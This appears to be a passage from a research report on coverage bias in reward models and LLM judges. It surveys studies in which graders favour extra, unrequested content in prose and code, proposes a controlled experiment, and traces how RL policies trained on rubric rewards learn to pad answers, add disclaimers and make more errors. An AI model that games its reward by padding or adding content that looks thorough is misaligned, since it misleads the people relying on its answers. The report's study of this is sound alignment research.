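The preset list comes from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. Its attributes did worst. Dropping the list accounts for much of the improvement, since GPT-4o did far better without one, even with no special training. This supports the worry that fixed lists miss what drives the scores. But part of the gap may exist because GPT-4o had to choose three attributes from the list for every pair, even when fewer than three fit.

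Even the best explainer's explanations failed at least one test more than half the time. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, 25% of explanations would pass both tests, so 38% to 48% is a moderate improvement on chance. The tests also don't account for the size of the change, so an edit that raises a score by 0.01 counts as much as one that raises it by 3.

### Scope broadening

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model and people had preferred different answers. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining explanations into six suspect mechanisms. One was scope broadening, which adds related applications or use cases beyond the task. The others were padding, polished language, restating the user's own details, a more assertive tone, and precise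 statements of uncertainty.

This is the most direct published evidence that a trained reward model has something like a coverage bias, but it is limited. He et al. give no separate figure for scope broadening, so its effect on the score and the number of pairs that showed it are unknown. There cannot have been many such pairs. If RM-Mistral-7B agreed with people on 70% of the pairs, all six mechanisms would have come from the remaining 15.

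A difference between reward model scores and people's choices is also an imperfect sign that a behavior is undesirable. Suppose the broader of two answers contains a factual error. People choose the other answer because of the error, but the reward model fails to detect it and scores the broader answer higher for its breadth. Scope broadening would then count as a suspect mechanism, although people might have been happy with a broader answer that was correct.

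Another difficulty is that the instructions forbid the rewriter to add new facts, examples or information relevant to the task when it adds a behavior, which makes it hard to broaden an answer. The rewriter can either break this rule or mention extra topics without saying anything about them, as in the published example, which names precision and recall but gives no value for either. The tests may therefore have measured a preference for answers that mention more, which would have little bearing on how the model scores a useful extra section.

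### Direct answers and broad answers

He and colleagues also used another 100 pairs to summarize what RM-Mistral-7B favors in general. Their list of 15 general preferences includes two that sound like opposites, though a reward model can favor both. One is for direct, task-focused answers with little unnecessary commentary or digression. The other is for broader contextual expansion, which means adding background, implications or applications beyond the immediate question.

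An answer can state its main point first and then cover related topics. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if the first sentence answers the question and 0.3 points for covering a related topic. A direct answer scores 1.0, a direct answer followed by a related topic scores 1.3, and an answer that covers the related topic but doesn't reach its main point until later scores 0.3. Comparing the first two answers shows that the model favors breadth, but comparing the first and third makes it look as though the model favors focus.

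Two published examples are consistent with this, though they involve different reward models. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B gave a score of 0.30 to a rambling answer about cattle in response to the question "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start and leaving the rest unchanged raised the score to 3.03. In the RM-Mistral-7B example, the task was to sort a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit into predators and prey. Adding context for each category raised the weaker answer's score by 0.74, and removing context from the better answer lowered its score by 1.03. Some of that context arguably belonged in a correct answer, since an elephant fits neither category well.

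The preference might also depend on the request, with a reward model favoring brevity for a factual question and breadth for a request for advice. A summary over many prompts would list both preferences. Nikulkov's reward model strongly favored directness on a simple question, giving its highest score to the one-word answer "Rome". When the answer was "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome".

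One of the two preferences may also not be real. The list of 15 summarizes the explainer's output without the two-way tests, and more than half of the explanations for RM-Mistral-7B failed at least one of those tests in the main evaluation. Lai and colleagues found a similar contradiction when their search listed preferences for both complex and simple answers in the same small judge. Scope broadening has somewhat better support than the general preferences, because every explanation behind it passed in both directions. Testing scope broadening separately on factual questions and open-ended requests, with the direct answer always in the first sentence, would show whether RM-Mistral-7B gives higher scores to breadth where nobody asked for it.

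## Evidence from code

Code allows the clearest test of coverage bias, because researchers can check correctness by running it. In prose, someone has to look up each added statement to find out whether it is true. A researcher can add a feature to a program, rerun the same tests and confirm that the program still does what the request called for. If a reward model then scores the longer program higher, the increase probably doesn't come from better performance on the requested task.

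Some additions are safer than others, as the date-sorting function shows.

| Addition to `sort_dates` | Can it change the sorted list? | What the original tests could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | No | The comment may be false |
| A function that nothing calls | No, unless its name clashes with another | People have to read and maintain it |
| A `newest_first` setting, off by default | Only through a coding mistake | The setting may not work when it is on |
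| A check that drops empty entries | Yes, if the list has any | The user may have wanted an error instead |

### What tests miss

Tests check a program only on the inputs they include. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a synthetic training set. The problem is to count the ways to arrange a flowerbed for inputs from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes these tests but would take far too long on the larger inputs. Tests this weak could also let through an added feature that slows a program down or breaks it in rare cases.

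Additions sometimes break working code. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that criticize one another's code, compares two attempts to add an argument to a table-writing class in the astronomy library Astropy. A 24-line patch added the argument and passed the hidden tests. A 32-line patch also removed an existing setting and added a method for reading tables, in response to one agent's question about what would happen if a user called that method separately. The longer patch failed the tests.

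A program can also pass its tests and still be hard to maintain or easy to attack. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, cites a study in which automatic checkers found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 programs written by ChatGPT. In another study it cites, exploits succeeded against about half of the server programs that worked correctly. An unrequested feature can make both problems worse, since it adds code to understand and may give attackers another way in. An addition may therefore make the program worse overall even when tests show that the requested function still works as before.

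### Where CodeScaler ranks programs wrongly

Zhu and colleagues built CodeScaler, a reward model for code, by further training Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model, on 52,574 pairs of programs. In each pair, the chosen program had passed every test and the rejected one had failed at least one. They also added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem. Programs were not labeled as better just for having extra features. Given a correct program and an incorrect one, CodeScaler scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time.

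Zhu and colleagues studied the reward model's mistakes on groups of eight programs that a language model had written for the same problem. They left out groups in which all eight programs passed the tests or all eight failed. The highest-scoring program failed the tests in 347 groups, and the lowest-scoring program passed them in 166.

| Mistake | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring program failed | Highest-scoring programs that passed | Code 28% longer, 37% more algorithmic keywords, preceding reasoning 38% longer |
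| Lowest-scoring program passed | Lowest-scoring programs that failed | Responses half as long, higher rates of multi-function design (+32%) and recursion (+18%) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly relies on length and keywords as signs of quality and undervalues concise, well-structured programs. In one published example, the task is to find how many swaps of neighboring balls it takes to move all the black balls in a row to the right. A correct 278-character program scored 3.97, while a 661-character program that wrongly moves the black balls to the left scored 7.53. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap means a 97% chance that the wrong program is better. Most of the extra length consists of comments explaining each step, so a preference for length or comments would explain the scores at least as well as a preference for coverage.

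The figures in the table are correlations, since nobody edited the programs and the comparisons are between programs written for different problems. Harder problems tend to need longer programs and have more failed attempts. Suppose eight attempts at an easy problem have 20 lines each and seven pass, while eight attempts at a hard problem have 40 lines each and one passes. If a scorer picks a winner and a loser at random for each problem, then over many such problems, both winners and losers will average 22.5 lines when they pass and 37.5 when they fail. This reproduces both patterns in the table, even though the scorer ignores length.

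The longer reasoning also suggests that difficulty matters. CodeScaler receives only the finished code when it provides rewards for training. If the same was true in this analysis, the reasoning before the code could not have affected the score, and its greater length more likely means that the problems were harder. A fairer test would compare each failed winner with a correct program for the same problem. The example with the balls does this, but it is a single pair chosen as an illustration.

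The result for multi-function design suggests that CodeScaler doesn't simply give higher scores to programs with more functions. If it did, correct programs with several functions should seldom come last. But the number of functions is a poor measure of how many features a program covers, since a programmer can write the same features as one function or as five.

Training on test results may have slightly weakened the preference for detail or formatting that CodeScaler inherited. On *RM-Bench*, Zhu and colleagues measured a 24.8-point gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons for the original Skywork model and a 20.7-point gap for CodeScaler. The improvement could be smaller, because the Skywork developers reported a gap of 21.8 points for the same model. These gaps cover the whole benchmark, not just its code questions.

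### Unused functions in working and broken programs

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on added code, testing LLM judges but no trained reward models. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program written by people. They removed all comments, then inserted a function from a correct solution to another problem. Nothing called this function, so the program's output stayed the same. The function lengthened the average program by about 64% in Python and by 19% to 22% in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go.

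Six judges read each problem and program, reasoned step by step and labeled the program correct or incorrect. Correctness was the only criterion in the prompt, which gave the judges no reason to favor extra code. The table shows how much the unused function changed the share of programs judged correct, in percentage points averaged over the five languages.

| Judge | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
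|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.4 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.0 | +3.1 |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted both correct and incorrect programs more often when they contained an unused function, as a judge with a general preference for more code would. It accepted more of the correct programs in all five languages, by 1.9 to 5.3 points. GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs in all five, by 2.9 to 7.0 points, with the largest drop in Python, where the unused function added most to the length. The two Llama judges accepted fewer correct programs and more incorrect ones, so the unused function mainly made them worse at telling the two apart. Moon and colleagues found no clear direction overall. Many of the changes are also small. With 200 programs of each kind per language,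 a change of 2 points is four programs.

The two-word comment "correct code" often had a larger effect. When Moon and colleagues put it at the top of correct programs, GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose by up to 34.3. An experiment that adds both features and comments would therefore need comments that don't praise the code.

In a follow-up, Moon and colleagues increased the number of unused functions, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python programs.

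| Unused functions | Length of correct programs, relative to the original | Correct programs judged correct | Incorrect programs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

With eight unused functions, Gemini accepted more than half of the incorrect programs, so a large amount of irrelevant code clearly made it more generous. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of complexity from that of length. There is a small hint in the results for one and two functions. Adding the second function barely changed the length, and Gemini accepted slightly more correct programs but fewer incorrect ones, so the number of functions alone had no obvious effect. Gemini was also the only judge that had already favored the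 added code, and GPT-4o might have become stricter with each extra function.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases before judging the Python programs. Adding an unused function still raised acceptance by 4.0 points for correct programs and 5.2 points for incorrect ones. Gemini only reasoned about what the test results would be. Running the tests would have given the same results with and without the unused function.

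These results are weak evidence about unrequested features, for two reasons. First, an unused function solves an unrelated problem, so a judge might take it as a sign that the program is unfinished or that its author misread the task. The `newest_first` setting, by contrast, belongs to the task and does something when the user turns it on. Second, the verdicts are too coarse to show whether coverage bias raises the score of one correct program above that of another, since a judge could call both correct.

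### What two code benchmarks measure

Two recent benchmarks compare scorers on code more broadly, but neither separately measures the effect of unrequested features. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tests dozens of reward models, most of them trained to give numerical scores, on about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight languages. One sample in each pair is better on one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. A reward model is right if it scores the better sample higher.

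Of the benchmark's five criteria, readability and maintainability come closest to measuring the harm done by needless features. Most of their pairs come from changes that programmers made to real projects to improve code style, and the later version counts as better. Paul and colleagues filtered out changes that served several purposes, so a change that tidied the code and also added a feature should not appear. The benchmark has no criterion for removing unneeded code, though some pairs may involve it, so a reward model could score well on all five criteria and still favor needless features.

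The results do show that judging correctness and judging maintainability are different skills. Random guessing would give 50% in both columns.

| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness pairs only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
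| Themis-RM-8B, trained on all five criteria | 91.8% | 86.1% |

Paul and colleagues trained the two Themis models themselves. The one trained only on correctness labels picked the more maintainable version 62.3% of the time, not far above chance. Such training would do little to lower the score for a needless feature, since the feature leaves the program correct. The full Themis models also accept a written instruction naming the criterion to apply, so a researcher could tell one to judge maintainability and see whether an overbuilt program's score falls. The published tests don't include this.

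Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on programs from *Aletheia* (2026), which edited incorrect programs in ways that tend to win a judge's approval and correct ones in ways that tend to lose it. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the correct program in only about 57% of pairs, compared with 72% to 75% for CodeScaler-8B and 81% to 83% for the largest Themis model. Superficial edits can evidently mislead a trained reward model about code. But the two programs in each pair differ in correctness, and both contain edits, so these figures can't show how adding a working feature would change the score.

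The other benchmark, BigCodeReward, uses votes from a website where people ask two unnamed language models for a program, run both results and choose the better one. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected about 4,700 such votes and measured how often a scorer made the same choice among the first program, the second and a tie. The paper calls the scorers reward models, but all 15 are prompted general models, which this report calls LLM judges. The highest agreement with the votes was 59.7% when the judges saw only the code and 66.2% when they also saw what the programs produced.

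The judges' prompt comes close to forbidding coverage bias. Its main criterion is that a program should implement every requested feature "without adding or omitting functionality". But the benchmark scores judges only against human votes. Suppose someone asks for a simple timer and votes for the program that also has an alarm and a history of past sessions. A judge that follows the prompt and picks the plain timer is marked wrong. Zhuo and colleagues let voters select reasons such as correctness, maintainability or interface design, but not unrequested features. If someone labeled the pairs in which only one program has such features, the same votes could be used to measure how often people and judges favor them.

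### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have added working, unrequested features to passing code and scored both versions with a trained reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy came closest by testing docstring notes on assumptions and edge cases, which add text but no features.

AI systems tend to write more code than necessary. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects, according to Kadam. One of the benchmark's prompts includes instructions to avoid unusual defensive checks and unnecessary abstractions. Kadam reports that explicit guidance on quality lowers the initial verbosity but doesn't slow its growth. He thinks preference training plausibly contributes, since reward models have tended to favor longer responses, but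 notes that nobody had directly studied this for code quality.

A direct experiment could use existing reward models and ordinary programming tasks.

1. **Write two requests for each task.** The plain request for the date function asks for a list sorted with the earliest date first. The extended request also asks for an option to reverse the order. About 300 tasks would do, each with thorough tests and a short program that fulfills the plain request.
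2. **Add one feature to the short program.** *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines a category of overengineered patches that could supply the kinds of additions. They include settings nobody needs, general solutions to specific problems, extra layers of wrapping and groundwork for future features. Apart from the addition, the code should stay the same character for character.
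3. **Check both programs.** The researchers run the original tests, compare the two programs' outputs on thousands of random inputs and test the new feature separately. They discard any pair in which the requested behavior has changed or the feature doesn't work.
4. **Make comparison versions.** One has a neutral comment as long as the added feature, one has an unused function of that length, and one has a small bug in the requested function.
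5. **Score every version under both requests.** The scorers should include a general reward model, one trained on test results and one that accepts written criteria.

The most informative comparison uses the same two programs under both requests. Let $y$ be the short program and $y^+$ the one with the added feature. For a request $x$, the reward for the feature is:

$$\Delta(x) = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y)$$

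Under the extended request, $\Delta$ should be large, because the short program lacks something the user asked for. Under the plain request, $\Delta$ should be near zero, or negative if the reward model takes maintenance into account. A reward model that responded only to length or style would give about the same $\Delta$ under both requests, since the programs don't change. If $\Delta$ is positive under the plain request and well above the effects of the comment and the unused function, the reward model has a coverage bias for code. Comparing $\Delta$ with the score lost through the small bug would show how serious that bias is.

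With 300 tasks, the experiment could detect fairly small effects. If $\Delta$ had a standard deviation of 2 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error for its average would be about 0.23 points. Estimates for each kind of addition would be less precise unless the experiment included more tasks.

Experienced programmers should also say which version they would accept into a project they maintain, without knowing the reward scores. They might welcome some additions, such as a simple check that prevents a common mistake. A third request could forbid additions beyond the stated task. If a reward model still scored the fuller program higher, it would be favoring something the user had explicitly ruled out, even if other programmers liked the feature.

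## What happens when a model is trained on rewards that favor coverage

A reward model's preference for added content may be hard to detect in its scores, but a language model trained on those scores, called the policy, can learn to add content to almost every answer.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from the original model. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities differ from those of the original model. If $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ the original model, $\pi$ the policy and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, training maximizes:

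$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The policy that does best by this measure has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}$$

If one kind of answer scores $\Delta$ higher than another and all else is equal, full optimization multiplies its odds by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. Suppose the original model adds an unrequested feature to 10% of its programs, and the reward model scores those programs 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of 0.2 means only a 55% chance that the program with the feature is better. With the penalty $\lambda$ at 0.04, the standard setting in *A Long Way to Go*, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the feature ends up in 94% of programs. With a penalty three times as strong, it ends up in 37%.

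The strength of the penalty also matters in practice, although real training usually stops before this optimum and real answers differ in many other ways. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model on rubric rewards for medical questions, answers grew from about 3,000 characters to about 12,000 with a penalty of 0.01 or less. With a penalty of 0.04, they grew to only 4,100, but the model also learned little of what the rubrics rewarded.

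GRPO can also enlarge small differences because it usually divides each reward's difference from the group's mean by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example, where four equally correct answers score 2, 2, 2 and 3, the answer with the extra feature gets an advantage of 1.73. If it had scored 2.01, its advantage would still be 1.73. A bonus of 0.01 would hardly matter in a group whose answers also differ in quality, but as the policy's answers become equally good on everything else, small bonuses account for more of the remaining differences in reward.

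A habit learned on one prompt can also spread to others. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that many rubrics share general criteria, such as being well organized. Once a policy finds an easy way to meet one of these, such as opening with a bulleted summary, training reinforces it at every step and on every prompt with that criterion. The same could happen with a learned reward model that gives a small bonus for, say, a closing section of related tips.

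### Length in early preference training

The first detailed evidence of this concerned length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated labels.

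| Dataset | Training pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length, within prompts | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain left among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

The preference for length grew during reward model training and again during policy training. The labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores rose steeply with length, most steeply for WebGPT, where the labels favored length least. The reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Policy training then made answers longer, which accounted for 98% of the gain in reward on WebGPT. The share was lower for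 Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models prompted to simulate annotators chose the resulting answers over the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The rates for answers from ordinary training were similar, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

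Training on length alone seems to have changed the content of the answers as well as their length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original RLCD model gave an average of 117 tokens and a win rate of 52%. The policy trained on length alone averaged only 98 tokens but won 64% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to be more descriptive as it wrote more. If so, rewarding length produced something like coverage. The study doesn't show whether the added description was useful, and its reward models are much weaker than recent ones.

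### A reward that counts listed content

With a rubric reward, the preference for content is written down, which makes its effects easier to trace. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, trained models on such rewards. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if criterion $k$ holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with a positive weight $w_k$ describe something desirable, and those with a negative weight describe something to avoid. The reward is:

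$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose someone asks what to do about a sprained ankle, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to see a doctor if the ankle can't bear weight | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to rest the ankle | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to keep the ankle raised | 3 | No | Yes |
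| Recommends running on the ankle | −4 | No | No |

The short answer earns 8 and 5 points for what it says and 4 for what it avoids, so its reward is 17/20, or 0.85. The longer answer adds the advice to keep the ankle raised, which earns the remaining 3 points and brings the reward to 1.00. It also says to hold ice against bare skin for an hour, which can cause frostbite, but it loses no points for this because no criterion mentions ice.

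A general criterion against medical errors might not reverse this result. If it had a weight of 2, the short answer would score 19/22 (0.86) and the longer one 20/22 (0.91), because the longer answer gains more points for the listed fact than it loses for the error. A second or third error would not lower its score further, since it has already failed that criterion.

### The medical and science experiments

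Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served only for evaluation. On the original model's answers to medical questions, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

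With the weak grader, much of the rising reward came from grading mistakes. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the grader had newly marked as met. In the medical run, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

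The strong-grader run is more informative about coverage because grading mistakes explain less of its result. The panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

The judges who didn't see the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The changes in the table come from unrounded scores.

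| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. The drop in accuracy goes beyond coverage bias.

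The judges' instructions probably sharpened the contrast. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but judges with other instructions might have valued the extra completeness more.

The trained model's losses also varied by setting. In science with the strong grader, its overall score fell by only about 0.3 points, although judges without the rubric preferred its answers to the original's just 37.6% of the time. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical strong-grader model lost 0.24 points overall. This loss may be smaller because its answers grew less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8 on the other medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's criteria are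 more balanced, but that can't be the reason, since the model had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics and the judges didn't see either set of criteria.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly listed what to include and rarely what to leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Criteria that reward the presence of something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of something or a check that the content is true had 8.6%.

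| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and topics present | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Forbidden content absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers had by far the largest gain. They are probably among the easiest criteria to meet, because advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer. The model also met slightly more of the criteria against incorrect statements, even though the judges without a rubric found its answers less accurate. These criteria may cover too few errors, or the grader may miss errors when it has to check many criteria at once.

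During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training to see which criteria were associated with this growth.

| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
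| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims was about the same. The model may have been no more careless per claim and simply made more claims. The drop in factual correctness may partly reflect this, because the judges' scale counts errors. It assigns a 5 to an answer with one or two minor errors and a 1 to an answer with five or more. If a tenth of all claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and one with 50 has five, so the longer answer would get a much lower score at the same error rate. The additional errors still matter to a reader who might act on any of the 50 claims.

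Mahmoud and colleagues describe this mechanism as correlational. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would correlate within each prompt even if neither caused the other. They ran only one training run per setting, and another run could have turned out differently. Language models made all the comparisons between the trained and original answers, so a preference shared by the judges would affect the results. The panel had been checked against medical and science experts on whether answers met given criteria, but the strong training grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did.

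*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some of the missing experimental evidence. Before any training, the researchers took a model's answers and added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for. On a scale of 0 to 100, the rubric reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The share of answers that passed a check for needless or repeated material fell by 25 to 38 percentage points. This comes close to showing a coverage bias in a rubric reward, although some of the additions may have met loosely worded criteria.

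The researchers then trained a separate policy for each subject and scored its answers for appropriateness, which includes answering the main request first and adding only what helps. The score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The reward for added material was almost as large in writing as in medicine, so rewarding additions doesn't always make answers worse. Extra material may suit a story or essay better than an answer to a medical question, but the researchers don't establish the reason.

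Their results also show that which model is preferred can depend heavily on the judge. In 300 comparisons of science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy 262 times and the original model 3 times. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy 15 times and the original 151 times. DeepSeek seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

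### Adding penalties and changing weights

If rubrics reward too much and penalize too little, adding criteria against needless content should help. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested this with the same medical prompts and the same original model, but a different grader. In one run, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. In another run, they used a language model to raise the weights of the existing absence criteria.

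They also tried a different kind of reward, which scores the answer sentence by sentence. Its precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and its recall $C$ is the ordinary rubric score. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and a rubric score of 0.80. Its precision is also 0.80, so the combined reward is 0.80. Adding five sentences, only one of which is necessary, raises the rubric score to 0.85 but lowers precision to 9/15, or 0.60. The combined reward falls to 0.70, whereas a reward based only on the rubric would rise to 0.85.

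GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward used in training | Preferred to the original model | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Absence criteria weighted more | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Same two standards, applied to each sentence | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Precision and recall, necessity based on the rubric | 68.0% | 3,533 |

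The original model's answers averaged 2,432 characters. Adding two criteria or changing the weights hardly shortened them, and judges still nearly always preferred the original model. On HealthBench, the two added criteria raised the win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%, while the new weights lowered it to 6.3%. In science, where the ordinary rubric did less damage, the two criteria raised the win rate from 38.6% to 42.5%.

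The fourth row shows that the form of the penalty matters. Its penalty uses nearly the same standards as the second row's, necessity and correctness, but applies them to each sentence instead of the whole answer. This likely makes a difference because a long answer almost always contains something needless, so all the answers in a GRPO group fail the whole-answer criterion, and the criterion can't make one answer more likely than another. When each sentence is judged separately, removing even one needless sentence raises the reward.

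Two published examples show how models behaved after training on the ordinary rubric reward. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the medical model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then started again several times, mostly repeating itself and recommending many of the same medicines. The science model correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as $2\pi$. It then added an unrequested check that looked thorough but introduced an error, claiming that the force was conservative and that the work should therefore be zero, before returning to the right answer.

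The precision reward penalizes useful information that the rubric's writer forgot, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it contributes to a criterion. The precision-trained model's success may also partly reflect the judge's instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues and favor accuracy over long lists. With another judge prompt, the model's answers still won 84.8% of comparisons, but Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat the test for the ordinary rubric.

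A single added criterion can help more if it has enough weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added one that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was between a fifth and a half of the original checklist's total. In the main medical experiment, ordinary rubric training lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. With the new criterion, appropriateness fell to 34.2, so the criterion prevented just under a third of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and penalizing needless tests left the score at 25.3.

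The researchers trace the problem to adding up the criteria one by one, which lets a policy make up for missing a key point by covering several easy ones. The score was 34.9 when they kept the same wording but grouped related criteria and gave credit only if an answer met a whole group. Halving the maximum length gave only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less.

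Other results on reweighting are mixed. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a policy's answers differ, and a stronger judge scored the resulting model slightly below one trained on the ordinary rubric. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each step worked better, raising the score by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. That judge also used rubrics, so these scores don't directly measure needless content. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) weighted criteria by how difficult they are and how well they separate good answers from bad ones, which made typical answers 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than ordinary rubric training did. The shorter answers could also have lost useful material.

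### What this implies for learned reward models

A rubric grader and a learned reward model can have similar effects on a policy, because both are imperfect measures of quality that the policy can learn to exploit. Yang and colleagues found that the training grader's score kept rising, reaching 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. They note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported the same rise and fall for learned reward models in 2023. The argument about the KL penalty applies to both kinds of reward.

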